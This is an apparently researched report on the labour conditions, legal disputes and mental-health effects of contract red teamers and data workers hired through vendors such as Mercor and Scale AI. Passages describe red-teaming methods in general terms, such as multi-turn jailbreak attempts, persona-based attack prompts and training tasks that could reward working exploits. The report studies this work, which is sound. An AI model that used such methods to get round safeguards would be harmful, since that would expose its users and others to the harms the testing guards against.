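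Part of the instability comes from how labs buy data. A lab finds its model weak at chemistry and orders a batch of examples, and the vendor stops work while the lab checks whether they helped. The lab may then want slightly different examples that take longer to make than the vendor budgeted for, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to hurry. The lab may also decide that it needs only organic chemists. Safety testing before a model's release is probably even less steady, because the lab needs many testers for only a few weeks, until the model is finished.

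Surge AI's workers call being dropped without explanation "the dash of death", because they log in to find no tasks on their dashboard. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in Longreads that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. In response, Mercor said it tries to give "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

These gaps between projects can matter more than the hourly rate. Someone paid $80 an hour for 20 hours a week earns $83,200 working all year, but $48,000 if projects are available for only 30 weeks. People with a permanent job can treat the difference as lost extra income, but contractors without one also have to stay available during the empty weeks, since a new project may fill within hours.

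### Secrecy and the unnamed client

Mercor's guidance for applicants describes project invitations that identify the client, but Katya's managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. Vendors commonly give projects codenames. According to Dzieza, workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, and some are so afraid of breaching an NDA that they invent a second codename for online discussions.

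One Mercor agreement lets contractors describe their work only in broad terms, such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Labs need some of this secrecy to keep jailbreaks and commercial plans from leaking, but that doesn't require vendors to hide the client's name from contractors. Hiding the name makes it harder for contractors to give informed consent.

Secrecy also weakens contractors when they negotiate pay. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that workers can't demand what they are worth while they can't prove what they have done. This particularly hurts security experts, who usually build careers on findings they can show. A researcher who reports a flaw in a popular browser can cite a public CVE number, but one who finds a jailbreak that works on every major model may be limited by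 an NDA to a vague line on a résumé. Vendors could help contractors without revealing their findings by issuing signed statements of the hours, field and quality of their work.

### What the software records

Mercor had its contractors install the program Insightful, which tracked their working time to the second. Dzieza reports that Mercor could deduct time the software classed as unproductive, and that contractors who stopped typing for a few minutes got a message asking whether they were working. Chris, a former reality television writer, saw colleagues disappear from the project the day after admitting they had run over a target time. He started switching Insightful off while he read instructions, and he finished slow tasks unpaid.

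Vendors say they need monitoring software to count hours accurately and stop people from using AI. Both aims are reasonable, but strict time limits can push people to cheat. A retail expert whose job was to make models fail had her target cut from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off her monitoring software, Insightful, and asked chatbots to help her write the questions and make them sound human.

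Monitoring software that treats typing as work suits red teaming badly, because a tester may spend ten minutes reading a long answer about a virus or planning how to turn a harmless conversation towards the real request. A tight time target also gives testers a reason to report the first easy jailbreak and skip the slow, multi-turn attacks that hired experts are supposed to be good at. Dzieza's interviewees did other work, so there is no direct evidence that this happens. A lab could check by comparing the findings of testers with and without a time limit.

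In October 2026 noyb, a European privacy group, filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over alleged surveillance on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026), noyb alleged that up to 19 trackers followed workers and recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could rebuild a work session as a video from the resulting file. Workers also had to repeat face checks without explanation, and four who asked for copies of their data received no answer.

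DiPLab's Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying the platform, also reported bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows about seven minutes a task, with no time for breaks or sleep. An expert would probably struggle to make careful judgements at that speed, although Le Bonniec did not say that the bonuses applied to expert work.

In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate. It says it discloses its practices, workers consent to them, and contributors see their pay rates before accepting a task. It also says a separate screen-recording tool runs only on certain projects, and only after the worker opts in and switches it on. Because workers who refuse may lose the project, regulators will have to decide whether their consent is free.

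According to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026), Scale published the screen tool's terms in August and plans to take about one screenshot a minute on selected projects, with video in some cases. The company warns that the images may include private messages and information about other people. At one screenshot a minute, 20 hours of work a week would produce about 1,200 screenshots. If a red teamer's project used the tool, some of those images would show working attacks, so the vendor would have to guard them as carefully as the findings.

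### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP tampered with two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to different AI models. The data vendor Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected, according to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from a law firm seeking clients among the victims. Mercor confirmed the attack to its staff on 31 March.

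A separate criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Mercor had not confirmed this figure or the full scope of the exposure. TechCrunch reviewed a sample of the allegedly stolen files. According to Futurism, the sample included references to Slack data and videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

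Contractors allege that the breach was much more extensive. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Other suits said Social Security numbers may have leaked. Some plaintiffs also allege that, before the breach, Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used interview recordings to train AI models.

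Mercor strongly disputed what it called speculative claims. It said it had acted quickly to remedy the breach, hired outside investigators and complied with the law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes one suit, which also names LiteLLM and another supplier and relies partly on an Illinois law about AI analysis of video interviews. That law requires employers to tell applicants how the AI works, obtain their consent and follow rules on deleting the recordings.

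The consequences could be worse for safety specialists than for most contractors. People can't change their faces as they can a stolen password, and a vendor's files might also connect a named virologist with work on dangerous pathogens, which could interest a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. There is no public evidence that the thieves took records of this kind. Still, stricter vetting would mean collecting more sensitive information about experts, so vendors should delete identity documents and screenshots once they have finished checking them.

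*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) reports, based on WIRED's interviews, that Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its training data had leaked. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, according to LLMBase's *Meta Pauses Mercor Partnership After Data Breach Exposes AI Training Secrets*, though Mercor tried to find them other work. The attack put both their data and their income at risk, and they could not have prevented it.

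### Contractor or employee?

Independent contractors in the United States generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Misclassification means treating someone as a contractor when the law counts that person as an employee. In California, courts usually decide this with the ABC test. They start by presuming that the worker is an employee, and the company must then prove all three of these conditions:

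- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business doing the same kind of work.

If the company fails to prove even one, the worker is an employee, whatever the contract says.

A red teamer in Los Angeles might choose her own hours at a data vendor but have to follow its harm taxonomy and score answers against its rubric. Her choice of hours helps the vendor prove that it doesn't control her. The vendor could also argue that a rubric only specifies the finished product, much as a customer tells a decorator which colour to paint a room. This argument is fairly strong if she invents her own attacks and hands in the results when they are ready.

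It becomes much weaker if the vendor also tells her how to attack. Mercor asks red-teamers to follow "taxonomies, benchmarks, and playbooks", and a playbook can prescribe the method as well as the result. Target times, screen monitoring and the threat of removal for working slowly would be more evidence of control. A court would consider all of this together, and her flexible schedule would not settle the question.

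The vendor's usual business is a bigger obstacle. If the vendor sells attack transcripts and graded answers to AI labs, the red teamer is making its product. A vendor that sets the pay, manages the project and checks the work before delivery is doing much more than introducing experts to clients. It might still describe itself as a marketplace, and Mercor's statement that it "connects elite creative and technical talent with leading AI research labs" fits that description.

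The last condition depends on the red teamer's career. If she runs a security consultancy with her own clients, the vendor may be able to show that she has an independent business. A salaried biologist who tests models at weekends doesn't meet the condition through expertise alone. Because the vendor must prove all three conditions, even a red teamer with her own consultancy would probably be an employee if testing models is the vendor's usual business.

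California exempts some contracts between businesses and some professional services from the ABC test, and courts then use an older, more flexible test called *Borello*. A penetration tester who trades through a registered company, negotiates rates and works for several clients is more likely to qualify for an exemption. In 2020, voters also exempted app-based transport and delivery companies through Proposition 22, but that exemption, as KTVU's *Lyft to pay $272.5M in California driver misclassification lawsuit* describes it, would not cover data vendors. Outside California, other tests may apply, so two testers doing identical work on one project may have different rights.

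### The wage lawsuits

Steve McKinney, who had worked on Outlier, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that he alleges Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when work exceeded its time limit. He also said the company took periodic screenshots and moved workers to lower-paying projects without notice.

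Scale agreed to a $12.5 million settlement while denying liability. It covers people who lived in California while working as contributors for Scale, its affiliate Smart Ecosystem or the staffing firm HireArt between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that the court has granted preliminary approval, so final approval is still needed. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,250 before legal fees. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, sees the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the settlement leaves undecided whether the workers were employees.

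In her suit against Scale, Chloe Agape said she joined as a contractor in November 2023 and became an hourly employee and then a salaried one within about seven months, doing similar work throughout. She also alleged that the time-tracking software did not count meetings and calls. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* notes that she filed in May 2025, on the day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale's pay practices. In a separate suit from January 2025, contractors alleged psychological harm from disturbing material.

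Mercor faced three class actions over misclassification in the six months before Dzieza's investigation appeared. The plaintiffs pointed to the company's "extraordinary control" over their work. Another case, *White v. Mercor*, followed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the claim that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits.

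In June, Mercor asked the Texas judge to send that case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). An arbitrator decides a dispute privately, and many arbitration agreements require each worker to bring a separate claim. If the judge agrees, the case could end without a public ruling on whether Mercor's contractors are employees. Dzieza reports a similar suit against Surge. A proposed class action filed in California in July accuses a platform that recruits college students of misclassifying its workers (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

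Settlements can also change how a company treats its workers. *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* (Koo, 2026) describes a gig staffing company that agreed in October to treat all its California workers as employees. Scale's $12.5 million settlement would compensate people for past work, but it is less clear whether anything will change for those who sign up next year.

### The case for flexible work

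Many experts have good reasons to want this work as it is. A virologist caring for a parent can test a model for three hours after dinner, and a salaried penetration tester can earn $80 an hour without changing jobs. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and found that people who joined Mercor early often felt well treated and liked having human supervisors. The worse-paid workers in the union survey valued flexibility, among other things.

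Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Scale told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" and that it worked hard to pay them fairly. Mercor's listings do warn that projects may end early, which supports Hagberg's point about expectations, but that warning doesn't justify unpaid work when a task takes longer than the vendor predicted.

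Employee status wouldn't necessarily end flexibility, because an employer can let staff choose their own hours. But it would cost vendors more, and some might respond by avoiding states with stricter rules. Specialists in California could then lose work they were happy to do as contractors. The supervisor's message about the $16 project suggests that Mercor already considers state law when it recruits.

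Vendors could fix several of the worst terms without waiting for the courts. They could pay for required training and for tasks that run over their time limit for a good reason, name the client before an expert accepts, and give a week's pay when a project ends early. For 50 red teamers working 20 hours a week at $80 an hour, the week's pay would total $80,000. A lab with a release date to meet could easily afford to include that in the price of the test.

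## Exposure to harmful material and its effects

Researchers have studied for years how disturbing material affects content moderators, who decide what social media platforms remove. Moderators see much the same material every day as Handshake's generalist red teamers, but there is much less research on red teamers. None of the studies below measured the mental health of virologists or penetration testers who work by the hour for a data vendor, so claims about them are based on studies of moderators, in-house red teams, volunteers or crowdworkers.

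### How red teaming differs from moderation

Red teamers help create the upsetting material they are exposed to, whereas content moderators review what strangers have written. To test a chatbot for racism, a red teamer has to invent a request, phrase it as a racist would and keep arguing when the model refuses. When the model complies, the tester reads the answer closely, records how harmful it is and starts again. Skilled testers produce more of this material than poor ones.

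For *AURA*, a study of people who moderate content, label data and red-team AI systems, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed a red teamer who prepared by reading white supremacist blogs, absorbed how people there used language, and then brought what they had absorbed back to the team to process together. The study also found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about having made the model produce harm.

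Researchers suspect several kinds of harm, including intrusive thoughts (unwanted memories or images that return outside work), emotional numbness, constant alertness to danger and moral injury. One participant in *AURA* felt less empathy and compassion, and another could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts about crime or children in danger. Two kept revisiting past decisions at work and felt guilty about them. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing or witnessing things that violate one's own moral code. It doesn't require physical danger, so a tester working at home could suffer it after a week of prompting a model to praise a massacre.

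In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming has risks of its own, and they compare each part of the job with an older profession. Red teamers play malicious characters as actors do, think through other people's suffering as therapists do, document horrors as war photographers do, and repeatedly review disturbing material as content moderators do. Some actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life, and the researchers think red teamers could react similarly.

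They also argue that taking part in harm affects people differently from watching it. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Red teamers know they are harming nobody, but that may not fully protect them. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker but still measurable when the learner communicated only by text, as a chatbot does.

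The virtual-reality experiment provides evidence of stress during a session, but little evidence about effects over the following month. Its participants also dealt with a victim who appeared to suffer, which is similar to persuading a model to play a frightened child but not to asking it for malware.

Pendse and colleagues write that red teamers report guilt, nightmares and symptoms of PTSD, but they collected no new data from red teamers, so their paper does not measure the harm. It also overstates the earlier research, for which it cites *AURA* and a newspaper article. Most participants in the *AURA* survey were moderators, nightmares were rare on average, and the researchers quote the two people with persistent guilt without identifying them as red teamers.

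In a January 2024 Boston Globe article, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong give a first-hand account of red teaming, which they say takes a deep emotional toll. They describe a dead face hanging by its hair that they expected to remember "for way too long", and a worry that being good at the job might show how sinister one's imagination is. Their account is good evidence that the work can disturb experienced professionals, but it can't show how common the reaction is because it comes from only two people, who chose to write about it.

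### What researchers have measured

*AURA* surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, then discussed the findings with 14 people in workshops. About three-quarters of the 67 were full-time employees, and only nine did any red teaming. On average, participants rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and the frequency of nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts at 2.56 out of 7.

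People who spent more hours a week with harmful material slept worse. The correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.43 for hours worked with such material without a break, which means that differences in unbroken hours account for roughly 18% of the variation in sleep. The material may not be the cause, because a heavy workload can spoil sleep even when the material is harmless.

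The red teamers had less exposure than the others, with a median of 15 hours a week and an hour and a half at a stretch, while most participants did 30 to 40 hours a week. If the amount of exposure matters, red teamers were at less risk in 2023. That may have changed since, because several already expected demand to grow faster than their teams could handle.

The workshop participants strongly agreed that the work caused psychological and physical symptoms, but moral injury was among the three problems they were least inclined to recognise. Only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence about red teaming. It does suggest that moral injury is less common in content work generally than the more dramatic accounts imply.

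Researchers have measured moderators' health more carefully. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied an international group of contractors and an American group, and compared the Americans with people in technical support and data labelling. Trained assessors also gave the American group clinical interviews, which are more reliable than questionnaires for diagnosing a disorder. The paper concludes that moderation may put some workers at higher risk. It does not conclude that moderation causes illness, because the researchers had not assessed anyone before the job began, and some people may already have been unwell. It recommends extending moderators' protections to red teamers, whom it did not study.

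*Organization Matters*, an interview study of red teamers in China, found that most companies offered no formal psychological help. Colleagues looked after one another or endured their distress silently, and one participant felt guilty about adding to colleagues' distress. Another, whose firm did red teaming for outside clients, said the company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Two of the 17 interviewees worked for outsourced teams of this kind, so their position was more like that of a vendor's contractors than the other interviewees' was.

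A woman at an e-commerce company told the same researchers that the team checking AI-generated pornography there had once been mostly male. A man who had left told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life, and a manager said it could damage men's physical health. Managers then moved the work to women, and new female colleagues started on it straight away. The researchers write that managers saw women as more stable and less likely to quit.

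The researchers treat this as a wider pattern, but the account rests mainly on one employee, and only two of the interviewees were women. Still, an unfair division of labour could plausibly develop this way, because each reassignment protects the man who complained and leaves the work to someone who hasn't. A vendor could unintentionally do the same by offering new projects to people who did well on earlier ones, since someone who quietly finishes a disturbing project may then receive another.

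### An experiment with targets of a stereotype

The clearest before-and-after measurements come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Twenty students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, which Koreans disparage as *jibangdae*, each spent 45 minutes trying to make a model such as ChatGPT or Gemini insult graduates of these universities. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

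| Measure | Change after the session | Size of the change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | – |

Cohen's d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied between participants. A value of about 1 means the average rise in distress was about as large as that variation. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 a large effect.

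Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. One said that the answers hurt, but that completing the attack also made them proud. Another heard the model's insults as the voice of society, because the model had learned from what so many people write. A participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make ChatGPT call *jibangdae* students inferior.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended further support. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, most were willing to take part again, and nobody contacted the researchers afterwards about lasting distress. People can find the work both upsetting and worthwhile, so a tester's enthusiasm is poor evidence that they are unharmed.

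Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of red teaming from the effect of reading insults or thinking about a painful subject for 45 minutes. They also didn't measure participants again weeks later. They excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested higher risk, and they offered free counselling, so vendors that do neither might see stronger reactions. The results are most relevant when a lab hires people to provoke abuse of their own group, as it may do when it wants native speakers to test for hate speech in their language.

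Strain could also make the safety findings less accurate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's mental state changes the scores they give when comparing chatbot answers. According to the paper, the evidence of strain comes mainly from moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare answers. A content worker in *AURA* said that becoming hardened to harmful material could cloud their judgement. A numb tester might score a cruel answer as mild, and the lab would then record the model as safer than it is. Labs could check for this by having testers rescore some answers from the first hour of a project during the last hour and comparing the scores.

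### What workers know before they accept

In its general red-teaming listing, Mercor promises that testers will be told the topics before they see any content, and that the more sensitive projects are optional. Keeping such promises depends on whoever writes the task, and warnings on crowdwork platforms vary widely. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks for platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Sixteen worked in industry, and nine had asked workers to write adversarial prompts.

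Some of these designers explicitly mentioned hate speech and explained why it might upset people. Others thought an honest description of the task was enough, or listed a keyword such as "toxicity" and left workers to draw their own conclusions. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen the worst content on the internet. Another decided with colleagues how much harmful content each part of the task should contain.

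Company rules rarely made warnings mandatory. One designer's company had guidelines on warnings but no consequences for ignoring them. Only one designer described a quality department that reviewed every task before launch. The academics needed approval from ethics boards, but all of them said their boards had exempted the work from the stricter rules on human subjects.

Designers also disagreed about how warnings affect the data. Several feared that a detailed warning would influence the answers or reduce the number of volunteers. One chose not to filter for workers willing to handle sensitive material, because they wanted people who would react strongly. Another had found that workers who got too little warning gave short, vague answers, possibly to avoid thinking about painful memories. Nobody had tested these beliefs. The worry about influencing answers makes sense if a researcher wants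 a spontaneous reaction to a biased job advertisement, but it hardly applies to red teamers, who already know that they are meant to produce something harmful.

Feedback often did not reach the people who wrote the tasks. One platform showed its feedback form only to workers who finished, so anyone who left in distress never saw it. One designer got around this by making a form appear when someone tried to leave. Another designer had stopped collecting feedback, believing that workers exaggerated. A third received a message in which a worker said a task had given him PTSD.

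For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives how to improve warnings about harmful material. In separate one-hour sessions, participants reacted to mock-ups, some with no way to opt out, some with a single switch for sensitive tasks, and some with filters for particular subjects such as cyberbullying. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings and a real choice. Designers worried that detail would put people off, and the platforms wanted to protect workers without interfering much or slowing recruitment. The researchers suggest adjustable filters and AI tools that help designers write warnings.

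The sample is small, and the participants discussed designs, so their preferences can't show which warning prevents harm. Crowd platforms also differ from expert vendors, where a recruiter may talk to the contractor and projects last for weeks. But vendors put more people between the lab and the contractor, and a warning can get lost along the way. For *SURE* (2026), a safety dataset that includes Korean prompts about suicide, researchers hired crowdworkers through a data company. They told the company to warn the workers and left the company to manage them. A frontier lab that buys through Mercor or Scale AI relies on the vendor in the same way, and the lab may be the only party that knows how bad the material is.

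A useful warning would name the subjects, specify whether the contractor will read, write or role-play the material, and estimate how much of it there is. "You will write about 20 conversations a day in which you pretend to groom a child" is far more informative than "sensitive content". The expert should see the warning before signing, when refusing means giving up only the application.

### Which safeguards a contractor can use

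The main argument for warnings is consent. *Worker Discretion Advised* summarises research on social media users suggesting that some warnings make people more anxious beforehand, especially people with past trauma. There is no comparable trial with paid red teamers. Hourly contractors can easily act on a warning if the vendor passes it on, and a person with a history of self-harm needs to know what a project contains even if the warning is unpleasant.

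In the Korean experiment, anyone could stop at any time with full pay, and one participant ended the session ten minutes early. A task designer in *Locating Risk* told workers that leaving early would not count against them, although they would lose their payment. Contractors on fixed-price tasks could face the same loss, and hourly contractors may fear that refusing a task will lead to fewer offers of work. Contractors who opt out need pay for the time they have worked and an offer of other work. Vendors that advertise an opt-out could publish how many people use it and whether they get fewer projects afterwards.

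**Shorter sessions and varied work.** *AURA*'s sleep figures give some support for shorter sessions. The evidence for varied work is less direct. Research on social workers found that a varied caseload helps protect against compassion fatigue, a gradual loss of sympathy caused by the job. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red teamers a mix of projects for the same reason.

When a contractor tests self-harm prompts for one vendor in the morning and violent prompts for another in the afternoon, nobody tracks their total exposure. Unlike salaried staff on rotation, contractors also lose pay when they cut back. Vendors could limit daily exposure with their time-tracking software and offer paid work on harmless material for the remaining hours.

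Moderators can reduce their exposure by blurring images, switching them to black and white, muting the sound or slowing a video down. Participants in *AURA* rated several of these tools highly, though more than a quarter had no way of blocking out part of an image. The tools help less with red teaming, because testers can't score blurred text or judge a muted voice model. Some researchers recommend playing Tetris soon after seeing a disturbing image, because the game may interfere with visual flashbacks. Contractors can do this at home for free, but it's unlikely to help with guilt about a written conversation.

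Testers can also use requests that someone else has written. A red teamer in *AURA* found it reassuring to run a prepared list and think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." For *SURE*, the researchers had language models write part of the dataset to reduce people's exposure. Labs can use these methods for routine categories of harm, but they hire experts to devise new attacks. Pendse and colleagues add that automation may leave people with the strangest and most disturbing cases, so a tester could spend fewer hours on worse material.

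Actors use de-roling routines to leave a character behind after a performance. They may move to another room, talk about the character as a separate person, or discuss with colleagues how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that remote red teamers use a separate computer profile or username for attacks and close it afterwards. Journalists who handle violent footage use similar rituals, such as imagining putting on a raincoat before they begin.

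No study has tested de-roling with red teamers, but it is cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone, so contractors may as well try it without waiting for evidence. The obstacle is payment, because monitoring software that tracks typing would probably class the time as idle. A vendor could add ten paid minutes to each session, which would cost about $13 at $80 an hour.

A tester can write about a fictional character ("Jake is a spy who wants...") instead of in the first person ("I want..."). Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested *PersonaTeaming* with 11 people who evaluate or red-team generative AI in industry. The tool rewrites attack prompts to suit a character the tester describes. Most participants began by describing themselves. They were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote as "I", and one said it "felt too close and I kept pulling back". Writing about a fictional character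 gave them some distance.

Deng and colleagues did not measure well-being, and all participants used the tools in the same order, which makes the tools hard to compare. The distance that a fictional character provides may also lead testers to go further and so read worse material than they would have produced as themselves. Contractors can easily adopt third-person writing, but it would be wise to combine it with a limit on hours.

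Pendse and colleagues cite a study of moderators that found lower distress among those who talked to coworkers. Contractors have trouble getting this support because many work alone and NDAs make them afraid to discuss a project at all. Pendse and colleagues point out that an NDA covering jailbreaks may not stop workers from discussing their feelings. Vendors could remove the doubt by stating in the contract that workers may discuss their health with anyone, and the work in general terms with others on the project.

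**Counselling.** Everyone surveyed for *AURA* had access to professional support, and 72% had used it, but only five of the nine red teamers had. One red teamer said that the well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning outside staff. The study of moderators linked the availability of counselling to lower distress but found no such link for using it. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to go, which could hide a benefit. Some moderators stayed away because they feared that the counsellor would report to their employer or that they would traumatise the counsellor.

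Counselling for contractors often ends too soon, because a project may last three weeks and symptoms can appear after the vendor has closed the account. Independent contractors in the United States also have no employer health plan. Pendse and colleagues suggest a cross-company organisation modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working enough days. A red teamer on $80 an hour would earn that sum in about 344 hours, whichever vendors supplied the work.

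Until such an organisation exists, a vendor could pay an outside provider for sessions in the six months after a project and receive only a bill that doesn't name the testers. Six sessions at $150 each for 50 testers would cost $45,000 if everyone used all of them. The lab could add that to the price of the test, as it could with notice pay.

### Schuster v. Scale AI

In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed in a federal court in California in January 2025, contractors alleged that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without proper psychological support. They said that the company misled them about the job when it recruited them and retaliated when they asked for counselling, and that the work left them with conditions such as PTSD. They asked for damages, new safety standards and a medical monitoring programme, in which a company pays for regular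 check-ups for people exposed to a hazard, including those not yet ill.

Scale answered that it gives contributors advance notice of sensitive material, lets them opt out at any time and provides health and wellness programmes. It also said it does not take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material. This denial may not fully contradict the workers' allegation, since a written prompt that describes child abuse to test whether a model refuses is different from an image of it.

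The dispute over safeguards may depend on details that a company's general policy doesn't cover. Workers gain little from a warning that comes after they have turned down other work, or from being allowed to opt out if they then get no tasks. The project instructions, the timing of each warning, and the hours offered to workers before and after they opted out would be better evidence than either side's summary.

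The contractors would find it harder to prove that the work made them ill. Research on moderators has not shown this either, because nobody assessed the workers before they started. Workers' compensation, the American insurance scheme that pays for job injuries without proof of fault, generally covers only employees, so a contractor who becomes ill usually has to prove that the company was at fault.

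In such a case, it would help both sides if contractors filled out a short, confidential health questionnaire before the project, at the end and six months later. An outside clinic would have to keep the answers, because contractors won't report nightmares honestly to a company that decides whether they get more work.

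## The ethical decisions left to the expert

A virologist who signs up to test a model has to make several decisions that the vendor and the law leave to them. They make the first when they are invited and know least about the project.

### Whether to accept the work

The best reason to accept the work is that criminals will attack the model whether or not experts test it. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, the Tech Coalition (2026) argues that testing lets companies fix weaknesses before offenders exploit them. The coalition is an industry group that works against online child abuse, but its reasoning also applies to malware and pathogens. A biologist who declines probably won't stop the release, and the lab may hire someone less capable.

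The main reason for doubt is that labs also use testing as publicity. Gillespie and colleagues write that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors. OpenAI featured its red teaming prominently on the launch page when it announced its video generator Sora in early 2024. Some critics call the practice "security theater", meaning precautions that look reassuring but change little. If a lab has already fixed its release date, an expert's work may only make the release look safer.

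There is little evidence on how often labs act on what testers find. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems companies have addressed, though their essay draws on observation and related research, not a count of findings. OpenAI has described cases in which it did act, such as GPT-4o's voice imitation, but it chooses which cases to publish.

Before taking a job, an expert should ask whether the lab can still act on the results. The vendor may be able to say when the model is due for release, which version the expert will attack, and whether anyone can delay the release. Testing after a release can still be worthwhile, because a lab can add filters to a model already in use. If the vendor can answer none of these questions, the expert can take the job for the money but has little reason to believe the work will protect anyone.

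Hiding the client's name makes it harder for experts to decide whether to accept the work. A chemist might gladly test a public chatbot but refuse to work on a model for a military customer, and can't tell from a project codename which one the job involves. Vendors could describe the type of client and the intended use without naming the lab.

Consent also depends on how easily the expert can say no. The University of Washington's *Who Sees the Dark for AI?*, a May 2026 essay about moderators and data workers, argues that the people least able to refuse disturbing work are often the ones asked to do it. A salaried penetration tester can refuse more easily than a freelance biologist who has waited two months for a project. But Gillespie and colleagues note that in-house red teamers may have secure jobs and still have no way to turn down a particular request.

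The Washington essay also suggests that developers should disclose in model cards, the documents describing a model's abilities and limits, what warnings reviewers received and whether they could refuse. Labs could publish this without revealing any findings, and experts considering such work would have more than a job listing to inform their decision.

### Testing or teaching

An expert may agree to measure a model's dangerous ability and end up improving it. Mercor states in its listing for vulnerability experts that a frontier lab uses the tasks to "train and evaluate" its models.

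Each task contains a copy of some software with a known flaw, isolated from other systems. For example, a login form might let an attacker run commands on the database behind it. If the lab asks the model to repair the form, one set of automatic checks tests whether the flaw is gone, and another tests whether people can still log in. The lab needs both because a model could remove the flaw by deleting the login page.

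To evaluate the model, the lab runs it on the task many times and records how often it passes. The lab can also train the model through reinforcement learning, using the same results as rewards and adjusting the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The contractor's work is the same either way, and the lab might not decide how to use it until after delivery.

| What the lab does with the task | What it rewards | Likely effect on the model |
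|---|---|---|
| Evaluates the model | Nothing | None |
| Trains it to repair software | A fix that passes both sets of checks | Better at defence, and at finding flaws |
| Trains it to attack | A working exploit | Better at attack |
| Trains it to refuse | Refusing a malicious request | Less willing to help attackers |

There is a good case for experts to help train models. Defenders have too few people to check all the software they protect, and a model that repairs flaws reliably would help them. Training a model to refuse malicious requests also makes it safer. The case against is that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so training it to defend software also teaches it part of an attack. An expert who accepts this when training a model to repair flaws might still reasonably refuse to write tasks that reward exploits.

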